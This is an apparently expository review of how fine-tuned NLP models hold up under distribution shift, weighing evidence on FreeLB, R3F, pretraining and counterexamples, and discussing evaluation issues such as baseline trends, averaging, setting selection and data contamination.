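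- On sentiment, names and most of the toxicity data, OOD scores rose with ID scores along a straight line, much as in vision.
- On question answering, OOD scores rose slowly up to a turning point and then quickly.
- On language inference, the curve was V-shaped, so OOD scores fell at first and rose only once the ID score was high enough.

The bends may occur because models learn shortcuts first. Matching words between question and passage helps on SQuAD but does little on AdvQA, which was designed to defeat such shortcuts. In natural language inference, word overlap may mislead the model until it is good enough to ignore it. Yuan and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't test it directly. They also removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines, so the real curves are less tidy.

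The curve is steep for strong question-answering models, so a small rise in the SQuAD score can come with a much larger rise on out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. FreeLB raised the SQuAD score by 0.37 points. Comparing T5-large with the larger T5-3B gives a rough slope. T5-3B scored 1.24 points more on SQuAD and 2.07 more on the three OOD sets, or about 1.7 OOD points for each SQuAD point. At that rate, FreeLB's SQuAD gain predicts an OOD gain of about 0.6 points, which leaves about half a point of its actual OOD gain as effective robustness.

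The same calculation for inference predicts a gain of 2.2 points, more than the 1.4 that FreeLB achieved. A line fitted to two models gives only a rough estimate, especially when the trend is curved, but it provides no evidence that FreeLB works better on inference than on question answering.

Testing the same method on several tasks and finding that it does no worse on question answering would refute the idea that question answering is the obstacle. BOSS comes close to this for FreeLB but does not cover R3F, so the idea remains open for R3F.

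### One passage and one review

What adversarial training promises is limited. If FreeLB worked perfectly, it would keep the loss low for every change to a training text's embeddings up to the limit ε:

L(X + δ, y) is small whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where X stands for the embeddings of the text, δ for the change and y for the correct answer. The promise covers a small region around each training example, with the answer held fixed.

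For the SQuAD passage on the weather, the question is what causes precipitation to fall and the answer is "gravity". Awadalla and colleagues set the limit, ε, to 0.6. Suppose that the passage and question have 100 tokens and that the embeddings of any two different words are 1 apart, though real distances vary. Replacing one word moves the input by 1, which exceeds the limit. Replacing all 100 moves it by √100, or 10, about 17 times the limit.

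Now take an invented review of a kettle: "Had it two weeks and the lid started sticking, so back it went." The question is why the buyer returned the kettle, and the answer is "the lid started sticking". Several things have changed at once:

- The vocabulary is different. The passage contains words like "condensation" and "vapor", and the review contains "lid" and "sticking".
- The style is different. The review drops its subject and puts "back" before "it went", which an encyclopedia would never do.
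- The question is about a person's reasons and not a physical cause. To answer it, a model has to know that "back it went" means that the buyer returned the kettle.

The promise does not apply to the review, because the review is not a slightly altered version of the weather passage or any other SQuAD passage. It has its own correct answer, so a model that kept answering "gravity" would be wrong.

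Protection against attacks may not survive a change of data either. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes OODRobustBench, a benchmark on which adversarial robustness degrades significantly under distribution shift. However, the models most robust to attacks on familiar data tend to remain the most robust on new data.

FreeLB could still help with reviews. Training for stability near each example might lead a model to rely on better features, and these might also work on reviews. The natural way to check is with test sets that resemble the change used in training. If the mismatch is the problem, gains should appear on those sets and be smaller on others.

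### When the test resembles the training

FreeLB's largest gain in BOSS, from 57.5 to 63.6 percent accuracy on AdvCivil, seems to fit the explanation that the kind of shift matters. Yuan and colleagues made this test set by automatically attacking Civil Comments with typos and distracting sentences, then had three people remove examples whose meaning or label had changed. FreeLB lost 1.6 and 0.9 points on the two other toxicity sets, which contain no such attacks.

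But AdvCivil is also the only dataset in BOSS on which models with higher ID scores did worse. FreeLB lowered accuracy on Civil Comments by 1.5 points, and by that trend its accuracy on AdvCivil should rise even without added robustness. The paper reports two different pairs of scores for standard fine-tuning: 87.2 percent on Civil Comments and 57.5 percent on AdvCivil in one table, and 88.6 and 50.7 percent in another. A line through these two points predicts 64.4 percent on AdvCivil for a model with FreeLB's ID accuracy, slightly more than FreeLB achieved. The prediction is rough, since label smoothing doesn't follow this line well, but the gain on AdvCivil is still poor evidence that FreeLB worked because the training change matched the test change.

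FreeLB did not improve scores on adversarial examples written by people, with a change of −0.1 on both AdvQA and ANLI. AdvQA's passages are nearly the same as SQuAD's, but standard fine-tuning scored 51.2 F1 on AdvQA and 93.1 on SQuAD, so a new kind of question was enough to cause a drop of about 42 points. Both FreeLB's training and these test sets are called adversarial, but the training moves embeddings slightly, while the test authors wrote entirely new questions.

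The mismatch explanation fits the results for natural shifts less well. FreeLB gained 1.3 points on NewsQA and 2.1 on SearchQA, although neither involves small changes to embeddings. Some of this gain reflects the higher SQuAD score, but a strict version of the explanation would predict no added robustness.

Label smoothing is a clearer example of a method that can achieve its immediate aim, making a model less confident, without improving accuracy on new data. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) reports an experiment in which BERT was trained on one collection of film reviews and tested on another, SST-2. Label smoothing raised accuracy on unaltered reviews only from 90.7 to 91.1 percent. When an attack called TextFooler succeeded, the model's average confidence in its wrong answer was 58 percent with label smoothing, down from 69 percent without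 it, but the attack succeeded just as often.

### Counterfactual and other matched examples

A more direct way to match training to testing is to add examples that break a spurious correlation. To make counterfactually augmented data, people edit a training example just enough to change its label, such as by changing "a gripping plot and a famous cast" to "a dull plot and a famous cast" and the label from positive to negative. The phrase "a famous cast" then appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts either, and the model has to rely on words like "gripping" and "dull" instead.

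Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, point out two weaknesses of such methods. The methods depend largely on human effort or on knowing the spurious correlation beforehand, and it is often unclear how many examples a model needs to learn a pattern. Their experiments show how much this number can vary.

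They used two test sets, HANS and PAWS, made to defeat shortcuts based on shared words. HANS tests models trained on MNLI. A typical item pairs "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" with "The manager saw the tourists". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second does not follow from the first. PAWS tests models trained on QQP, where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. It includes pairs made by swapping words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

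When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy on other HANS examples quickly reached 100 percent. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90 percent even with all 11,990 training examples. The difference probably comes from how the datasets were made. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. Perfect accuracy on HANS may therefore mean only that a model has learned the templates.

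Training on one such set helped little with the other. Tu and colleagues also trained BERT-base on QQP together with three other datasets, including HANS and MNLI, and tested it on PAWS. Leaving out HANS lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI, an ordinary dataset, lowered it by 3.6 points. Examples aimed at a specific weakness can fix that weakness without making the model robust in general, much as training on one image corruption protected mostly against that corruption.

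A method that trains only on small changes but reliably raises both effective and relative robustness on plain dataset shifts would be evidence against the mismatch explanation. No such method has appeared in vision or language. The closest is the adversarially trained image model that did well on paintings and other renditions, but that success did not extend to ImageNetV2. FreeLB's possible half-point gain on question answering is too small and uncertain to count as evidence against the explanation.

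A more decisive test would vary only the change used in training. One model would train on SQuAD with noise added to its embeddings, another with synonyms swapped in, and a third with passages rewritten in the style of reviews. All three would then be evaluated on the Amazon test. If rewriting helped no more than noise, mismatch would be a poor explanation. Mismatch fits most of the evidence, but it remains unproven because none of the studies discussed here ran this experiment.

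### How much does pretraining already supply?

Pretraining makes language models more robust. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and similar models with older ones on seven datasets. The older models included LSTMs and convolutional networks, which started from ready-made word vectors (word2vec and GloVe) but had no other pretraining. To create shifts, the team split a dataset by source or topic, or paired two similar datasets.

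Their main measure was the drop from ID to OOD performance, which can mislead when models differ in ID accuracy. But several models had nearly the same ID accuracy after training on IMDb, a collection of long film reviews by ordinary viewers. The table shows how these models did on SST-2, which contains short reviews by professional critics.

| Model | IMDb accuracy (ID) | SST-2 accuracy (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
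| ConvNet with GloVe | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| ConvNet with word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT-Large | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 |

When trained on IMDb, BERT-base beat the LSTM by only 0.5 points on IMDb but by 7.7 on SST-2, so its higher accuracy on IMDb can explain little of its advantage on SST-2. That advantage is much larger than any gain FreeLB has produced on a natural shift, but it depends on the direction of the shift. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, BERT-base lost 4.4 points, the same as the ConvNet with word2vec.

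The team also tested reading comprehension on news articles, the closest of their tasks to SQuAD. When models trained on CNN articles were tested on Daily Mail articles, exact match fell by 9.3 points for an older model and by 6.6 for BERT-base, while RoBERTa gained 0.7. When trained on Daily Mail articles, the older model and BERT-base scored higher on CNN than on Daily Mail. The CNN questions were apparently easier, so the size of a drop in one direction partly reflects question difficulty.

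It is less clear why pretraining helps. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that pretrained models are robust simply because they are more accurate, as higher accuracy often fails to narrow the gap. The amount of text does not fully explain it either, since GloVe's vectors came from about 840 billion tokens and BERT's pretraining used only about 3 billion. The researchers think the variety of the pretraining text and the task of predicting hidden words are partial explanations. Larger versions of BERT were not consistently more robust, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, was more robust.

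### Pretraining needs a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue, more specifically, that a pretrained model can learn from the few training examples that contradict a spurious correlation. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, and in 727 of them the second sentence does not follow from the first even though all its words occur there. These examples resemble those in HANS, and QQP has 247 that resemble those in PAWS.

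| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from chance (50 percent) to 62.5 percent, and models with better pretraining scored higher still. On PAWS, pretraining barely helped, and BERT-base did worse with it than without it. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to PAWS being so difficult that 247 examples are too few.

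To check that the counterexamples mattered, they removed MNLI training examples in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with the pairs that share the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and with 6.4 percent removed, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause a similar drop. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning the pattern from rare examples, but hadn't by itself taught them to handle it.

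Longer fine-tuning also helped. An earlier study had reported 53.8 percent on HANS for BERT-base, and Tu and colleagues reached 62.5 after training for up to 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI rose by only half a point. The model needed more time to learn the rare examples, and a developer who watched only ID accuracy would have stopped too early. A fair test of a robustness method on such data therefore requires training the baseline for just as long.

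Pretraining can also be a disadvantage. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained ones had less robust representations than older ones after exposure to noisy data. The ability to learn from a few unusual examples might be harmful when those examples are wrong, although this link to Tu and colleagues' account is speculative.

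### Does pretraining leave nothing for the methods to add?

This explanation can account for the null result on question answering only if pretraining had already removed most of the avoidable loss. It had not done so in encoder-only models like those that Awadalla and colleagues combined with FreeLB and R3F. BERT-Large, for example, lost 11.5 F1 on Reddit posts, while people lost 2.9. There was plenty of room for improvement, but the methods produced no noticeable gain.

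Newer models may have less room for improvement. T5-large lost only 4.1 points on the sets that Yuan and colleagues rejected as too easy. Those sets contain 29,753 questions, which matches the combined total of Miller and colleagues' newspaper, Reddit and Amazon sets. Even if all the loss came from Reddit and Amazon, it would average about 6 points there, roughly half of BERT-Large's loss, although the two models score nearly the same on SQuAD. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies may have prepared or scored the data differently. T5 also generates its answers as text, which may help.

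Results from much larger models do not settle this question. With examples in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averaged 60.6 F1 on BOSS's three OOD sets for question answering, compared with 50.8 for the fine-tuned T5. The whole advantage comes from SearchQA, since on AdvQA and NewsQA together, text-davinci-003 averaged 56.2 and T5 57.5. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the large models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

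Tu and colleagues' experiments with multi-task learning come closer to testing whether pretraining makes other methods unnecessary. In these experiments, they trained each model on its main task together with related datasets.

| Model | HANS, one task | HANS, several tasks | PAWS, one task | PAWS, several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 68.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

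On HANS, the extra data helped BERT but not RoBERTa, which had about ten times as much pretraining text. That would make sense if the additional pretraining had already supplied the benefit. But on PAWS both models gained more than 9 points, so even RoBERTa had much left to learn. In-distribution accuracy changed by a point or less in every case.

The extra data seems to have worked the same way as pretraining. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of the PAWS-like examples from QQP, accuracy on PAWS with multi-task learning fell from 45.9 to 38.2 percent, close to the score without the extra datasets. When they removed 228 random examples instead, it fell only to 44.3 percent. The extra datasets helped the model learn from rare examples in its main training data but could not replace those examples. SQuAD contains no product reviews, so neither pretraining nor multi-task learning has such examples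 to build on when the model is tested on Amazon reviews.

A direct test would be to train the same network with and without pretraining, and each version with and without FreeLB. If FreeLB added as little robustness to the version without pretraining, pretraining could not be the reason FreeLB failed. None of these language studies made this comparison. Miyato and colleagues got larger gains from adversarial training on networks with much less pretraining, but they measured only ID performance.

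Vision research has something close to this test. Many of the adversarially trained networks in Taori and colleagues' study were trained only on ImageNet, so earlier pretraining could not have made the method redundant, yet they showed no consistent gain on ImageNetV2. Pretraining may limit how much FreeLB can add to a strong language model, but adversarial training can fail to help on a dataset shift even without pretraining.

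## Could the evaluation hide real gains?

The tests of FreeLB and R3F on question answering could have missed a gain of about a point, or a larger gain on one kind of text, but are unlikely to have missed a large gain on most kinds. Critics have objected to nearly every part of such tests, including the measure of robustness and the choice of data, but several of these objections matter more for other methods than for these two.

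### Gains in both scores

Any model on the baseline trend has an effective robustness of zero, however good it is. The table shows this for five SQuAD models from Miller and colleagues' study. The last column gives each model's distance from a line through AllenNLP BiDAF and BERT-Large on ordinary axes.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 0 |
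| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | −1.0 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | −0.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 0 |
| Tuned BERT-Large | 93.3 | 82.5 | +0.7 |

A shop that replaced Jenga with BERT-Large to answer questions about its product reviews would raise its F1 score from 64.1 to 80.8. Effective robustness would rise by only 1 point, so someone who looked only at that measure would see almost no reason to switch.

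Effective robustness is therefore the wrong measure for choosing a model, which is why Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness. Awadalla and colleagues report only effective robustness, so their null result does not show whether FreeLB or R3F raised accuracy both in and out of distribution by moving models up the trend.

FreeLB's gain of about a point on question answering in BOSS suggests that the method helps slightly. If the gain holds up, it is real progress and a developer might want it, but it is small next to the 16.7 points from a better pretrained model.

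### What an average can hide

Awadalla and colleagues' main OOD score weights 15 datasets equally. If a method added 3 points each on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews but nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. At least four of the 15 datasets take all their passages from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, so more than a quarter of the weight goes to familiar text.

Equal weighting is a choice that can affect which model looks best. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied this within four benchmarks for large language models in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They first checked whether models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts by shuffling each model's results across the prompts and comparing the shuffled results with the real ones. Shuffling keeps each model's average but destroys any pattern. The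 real results were more alike from prompt to prompt than expected by chance. A benchmark with many similar prompts therefore counts the same strength or weakness many times.

Ailem and colleagues then reweighted the prompts, for example to favor unusual ones. This changed scores by up to 10 percent and moved models up or down by up to 5 places out of 14. The right weights depend on what a user will ask, so none of these weightings is the correct one.

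An average can also hide losses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the usual linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can come from pooling different kinds of test examples. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent on four-fifths of an OOD test set but lowers it from 50 to 40 percent on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 66 to 72 percent, so the model appears to improve under the shift even though its accuracy falls on a fifth of the examples.

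OODSelect searches widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which higher in-distribution accuracy does not predict higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Such a search could pick out examples that good models happen to miss, so it matters that the groups are semantically coherent.

Awadalla and colleagues plot each of the 15 datasets separately, and the plots show little sign that an average is hiding a large gain from FreeLB or R3F. In a smaller study by Lee, Kang and colleagues, adversarial changes to embeddings improved results by only about half a point on Reddit and Amazon, the two datasets where an average would be most likely to hide a useful gain. For R3F, Awadalla and colleagues' plots are the only evidence.

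### Trends that bend or run backwards

Effective robustness depends on the baseline, and a straight line can be a poor baseline. The trends for question answering in BOSS are curved, and so is the trend on DROP. Suppose four ordinary models with SQuAD scores of 75, 80, 85 and 90 have OOD scores of 46, 48, 50 and 60. The best-fitting straight line predicts 53.2 for the third model and 57.6 for the fourth. The third then appears to have an effective robustness of −3.2 and the fourth +2.4, though both are ordinary models. Errors of this size would be larger than any average gain that FreeLB has shown.

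A simple remedy is to compare each model with ordinary models that have nearly the same ID score and preferably the same pretrained weights. The weights matter because some models have quirks that no trend predicts. XLNet scored nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points lower on New York Times articles than on SQuAD, while similar models lost far less. The drop remained when Miller and colleagues standardised the punctuation and special characters. If someone had added a robustness method to XLNet and compared it with BERT, this drop could have hidden a substantial gain.

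Models with better ID scores can even do worse on OOD data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. They produced 1,000 classifiers by taking ten networks pretrained with different random seeds, freezing all but the last layer, and retraining that layer with ten more seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Among classifiers built on the same network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose.

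The ID accuracies covered a narrow range, which made the inverse trend hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of a group to rely on different features. The ID accuracies of these classifiers covered a much wider range, and the trend became obvious. They also found inverse correlations, to differing extents, on four of five other datasets, including the waterbird images used to test group DRO.

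A simple example shows how this can happen. Let y be the quantity to predict. One feature predicts y equally well everywhere, with an average squared error of 0.25. A second, spurious feature equals y + αn, where n is random noise with a variance of 1 and α depends on the source of the data. If α is 0.1 in the training data, using the spurious feature as the prediction gives an error of 0.01. If α is 2 in the new data, the error is 4. A model that relies on the spurious feature has a lower error on ID data and a much higher error on OOD data than one that relies on the first feature. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss if the shift is large enough.

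Earlier studies may have missed these inverse trends because of the models they included. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the trends disappeared. The remaining classifiers had nearly equal ID accuracies but widely varying OOD accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line.

Even with an inverse trend, a method that gave up 1 point on SQuAD and gained 5 on other datasets would stand out above the baseline. But researchers who tune for the highest ID score might never see the version of the method that makes this trade. Teney and colleagues cannot estimate how common inverse trends are. In the literature they reviewed, one research group's results showed an inverse trend on three natural language inference benchmarks but a positive one on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

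### Can a benchmark miss reliance on spurious correlations?

Many robustness methods aim to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks cannot test whether they succeed. A model that relies on a shortcut that fails on new data should do well on in-distribution (ID) data and badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. But on these benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy generally have higher OOD accuracy too, and standard training often does best. The paper attributes this to OOD datasets in which the spurious correlations do not change in a way that hurts models relying on them.

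Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article about this work, gives the example of a model that must tell cows from camels. If the cows usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, the model may learn the background instead of the animal. The table uses invented accuracies to show what happens with two different OOD tests.

| Model relies on | ID test | New photos, usual backgrounds | New photos, mixed backgrounds |
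|---|---|---|---|
| the animal's shape | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| the background | 95 | 95 | 50 |

With the usual backgrounds, the model that relies on the background is more accurate on both tests. If ordinary models also keep their ID accuracy on these photos, both models lie on the baseline and have an effective robustness of zero. A method that turned the background-reliant model into the other one would look harmful because accuracy would fall on both tests, and its benefit would show only on the photos with mixed backgrounds.

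This objection may apply to Miller and colleagues' four question-answering test sets, which isolate the effect of the source text by keeping SQuAD's instructions and interface. If that setup encouraged questions that repeat words from the passage, matching words probably works as a shortcut on the new sets too. A method that stopped models from relying on word matching might then gain little on them.

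But FreeLB also gained nothing on AdvQA and ANLI, whose examples people wrote to defeat such shortcuts. The objection is stronger for methods such as IRM and group DRO, which target correlations that vary between domains or groups. Their failure on a benchmark without such variation is only weak evidence about whether they can remove a harmful shortcut.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a similar distinction to explain the mixed results in vision. Methods that use group labels or compare domains have an advantage on datasets such as Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, where a simple spurious signal changes strongly. Shifts like those in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so they meet the methods' conditions less well.

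Even on a suitable test, the amount of training data affects the result. On one version of Colored MNIST with 500 training examples, IRM reached 72.0 percent OOD accuracy and standard training reached 69.0 percent. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.0 and 90.0 percent. IRM's lead shrank from 3 points to 1, so a researcher with plenty of data could conclude that IRM hardly helps. Both leads are uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs was 2.2 to 2.5 points with the smaller training set and about 1 point with the larger one.

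### Different texts or different questions?

Most dataset shifts also change the annotators, the style of question and the length of the marked answers. Human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so a model's lower score on NewsQA doesn't necessarily come from a weakness with news articles.

Differences in answer conventions alone can lower a model's score by many points. One SQuAD question asks how many student newspapers there are at Notre Dame, and the reference answer is "three". If another dataset's annotators had marked "three newspapers" instead, a model that answered "three" would get an F1 of 67 and no exact-match credit, even though its answer is right.

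Miller and colleagues separate the possible causes of a change in loss with a simple identity:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here S is the original test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ is the new test set, drawn from D′. The first difference on the right is the effect of years of tuning models to the original test set. The second is the effect of the shift from D to D′, and the third comes from chance in sampling the new questions. In most comparisons between datasets, the second difference combines the effects of new text, new annotators and new conventions.

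The new Wikipedia set is a check on this, although its collection differed from the original in two ways. The team hired workers directly rather than through an intermediate platform, and each worker wrote questions for at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. Even so, 95 percent of the models scored within 2.7 F1 of their SQuAD results, so the collection procedure cannot account for most of the much larger losses on Reddit and Amazon.

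Confounding also matters less for comparing methods than for measuring how far scores drop. An ordinary model and the same model trained with FreeLB are tested on the same questions and conventions. If unfamiliar conventions lower both scores by 5 points, the difference between them stays about the same. Conventions could hide a gain if they accounted for nearly all the loss, since a robustness method would then have little to recover. The controlled sets rule that out for Reddit posts and product reviews.

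### How small a gain would have shown?

Awadalla and colleagues' check with six runs of RoBERTa-Large is the best guide to how much chance affects their results. They describe the differences in average effective robustness as negligible but don't give a standard deviation in the text, so readers can't calculate the smallest detectable gain from their description.

If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between one FreeLB run and one ordinary run has a standard deviation of √2 · s. A true gain would need to be about 2.8s to reach two standard deviations. For hypothetical s values of 0.2 points and 1 point, that would be about 0.6 and 2.8 points. Averaging six runs of each kind would lower the required gain to about 1.2s.

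The limited number of test questions also makes scores on some individual datasets seriously uncertain, but not the average over all 15. BERT-Large's Amazon score, based on 9,885 questions, has a 95 percent interval of about 0.65 points either way. If questions vary about as much elsewhere, the interval would be about 2.5 points either way on RACE, a set of English exams with 674 questions, and about 0.3 points either way for the average.

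BERT-Large lost about 9 points more on Amazon than people did. A method that closed a third of such a gap on most datasets would raise the average by several points. Awadalla and colleagues called the differences between runs negligible, which they would hardly have done if runs differed by that much. An improvement of several points should therefore have stood out, though one of half a point might not have.

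However, the six runs used ordinary fine-tuning, and FreeLB or R3F might vary more between runs. Repeating a run with a different seed also doesn't show whether other settings would have worked better.

### Choosing settings on familiar or unfamiliar data

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, and the data used to choose them can determine whether the method appears to work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. The scores in this table are invented.

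| Setting | Ordinary training, ID | Ordinary training, OOD | New method, ID | New method, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 92.6 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 60.4 | 91.5 | 63.0 |

If researchers choose the setting with the best ID score for each method, the new method gains 0.1 OOD points. If they choose by OOD score for both methods, it gains 2.0 points. If they tune only the new method on OOD data, it appears to gain 3.0 points, but a third of that comes from treating the two methods unequally.

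Teney and colleagues object to choosing models by ID score because this can discard the models with the best OOD performance. On waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers from different years, the training pass with the best ID accuracy generally did not have the best OOD accuracy. They also criticise studies that train every model to nearly the maximum ID score and then report no relationship between ID and OOD performance, because those models cover only a narrow range of the possible ID scores.

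This could have affected Awadalla and colleagues' null result for adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA. They trained these models for 10 or 15 passes through the data and kept the version with the best F1 on validation data. An earlier version might have done better on other datasets. This concern doesn't apply to FreeLB and R3F, which each had one fixed setting.

Choosing by ID score is still the realistic test for a developer who doesn't know what data a model will be used on. A developer with labelled examples from the new source could simply train on them.

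Loose evaluation can also create gains that aren't real. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and concludes that most of the gains reported before DomainBed came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. Its own benchmark uses the same networks, data splits and selection procedure for nine methods that combine several kinds of input. A strict protocol may miss gains from a method that needs unusual settings, but without it, researchers can't tell a better method from more careful tuning.

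### Models without a clear training distribution

A deeper problem with comparing fine-tuned and zero-shot models is that SQuAD is in-distribution (ID) only for models trained on it. A zero-shot model has learned from a large collection of other text, so treating its SQuAD score as ID is a convention, which can make the model look more robust than it is.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of ID test can change which image models appear more robust. The paper compares classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test used images from YFCC.

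The reversal can happen even when two models do equally well on the OOD test. Suppose an ImageNet model scores 70 percent on ImageNet and 40 percent on YFCC, a YFCC model scores 40 percent on ImageNet and 70 percent on YFCC, and both score 55 percent on the OOD test. An ordinary ImageNet model that scores only 40 percent on ImageNet would probably do much worse than 55 percent on the OOD test, so the YFCC model looks robust by comparison. If YFCC is the ID test instead, the ImageNet model looks robust for the same reason.

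Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID tests, w₁, w₂ and b are fitted constants, and expit is the inverse of the logit function. The baseline is then a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained models on samples of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They repeated the analysis with LAION, another collection of images and captions. The table gives average effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, sketches and ObjectNet.

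| Models | Second ID test | ImageNet as the only ID test | Both ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | YFCC | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Trained on YFCC | YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Trained on ImageNet | LAION | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on LAION | LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Larger CLIP models trained on LAION | LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |
| CLIP from LAION, ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| CLIP from LAION, WiSE-FT | LAION | +8.3 | +4.7 |

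With two ID tests instead of one, nearly all the apparent robustness of CLIP models without fine-tuning disappears. The plane fitted to both tests also predicts accuracy much better. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 with one ID test to 0.98 with two. The large ρ values for CLIP in earlier studies may therefore overstate its robustness, because those studies used ImageNet as the only ID test.

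WiSE-FT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning falls from 9.6 points to 2.7, and most of its remaining robustness is on renditions and sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what the "training distribution" of a model with averaged weights is. Relative robustness, the raw change in OOD score, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the choice of ID test.

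A broad training set that improves OOD accuracy, as CLIP's does, is valuable even if a second ID test makes the improvement predictable. But the results suggest that CLIP's advantage comes from its data rather than from a special ability to handle unfamiliar images.

Zero-shot language models may be above the SQuAD trend for a similar reason. They haven't learned SQuAD's answer conventions, which lowers their SQuAD score and therefore the OOD score the baseline predicts. Testing this would require a second ID test that represents the pretraining text. Shi and colleagues note that their method needs full knowledge of each model's training data, which developers often keep private, and leave language to future work.

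Pretraining data may also contain the test questions. Awadalla and colleagues use SQuAD's development set as their ID test, and its answers are public. Miller and colleagues compared models' scores on the development set with their scores on SQuAD's hidden test set. The scores were closely related except for three models, all of which turned out to have trained directly on the development set.

Contamination can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Suppose a model would score 60 F1 on an OOD set but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. Its score rises to 64, which looks like 4 points of effective robustness. If it has also memorised a tenth of SQuAD, where it would otherwise score 70, its SQuAD score rises to 73. With a baseline slope of 1.6, the expected OOD score then rises by 4.8 points, which is more than the 4 points the model gained, so it looks slightly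 less robust than it is.

Pretrained image models raise the same concern. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test domain but doesn't mention pretrained weights, which may leak information about that domain. The concern is smaller for FreeLB and R3F, because a model trained with either method can start from the same pretrained weights as its ordinary counterpart, so any leaked information is available to both.

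### Tests that have become too easy

A method cannot show a gain on a test that ordinary models already pass. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked how common this is in language research. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from 177 publications and fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. On 14 of the out-of-distribution pairs, at least one model scored over 90 percent on in-distribution data and lost no more than 3 points on out-of-distribution data. Researchers can no longer learn much about a robustness method from those pairs.

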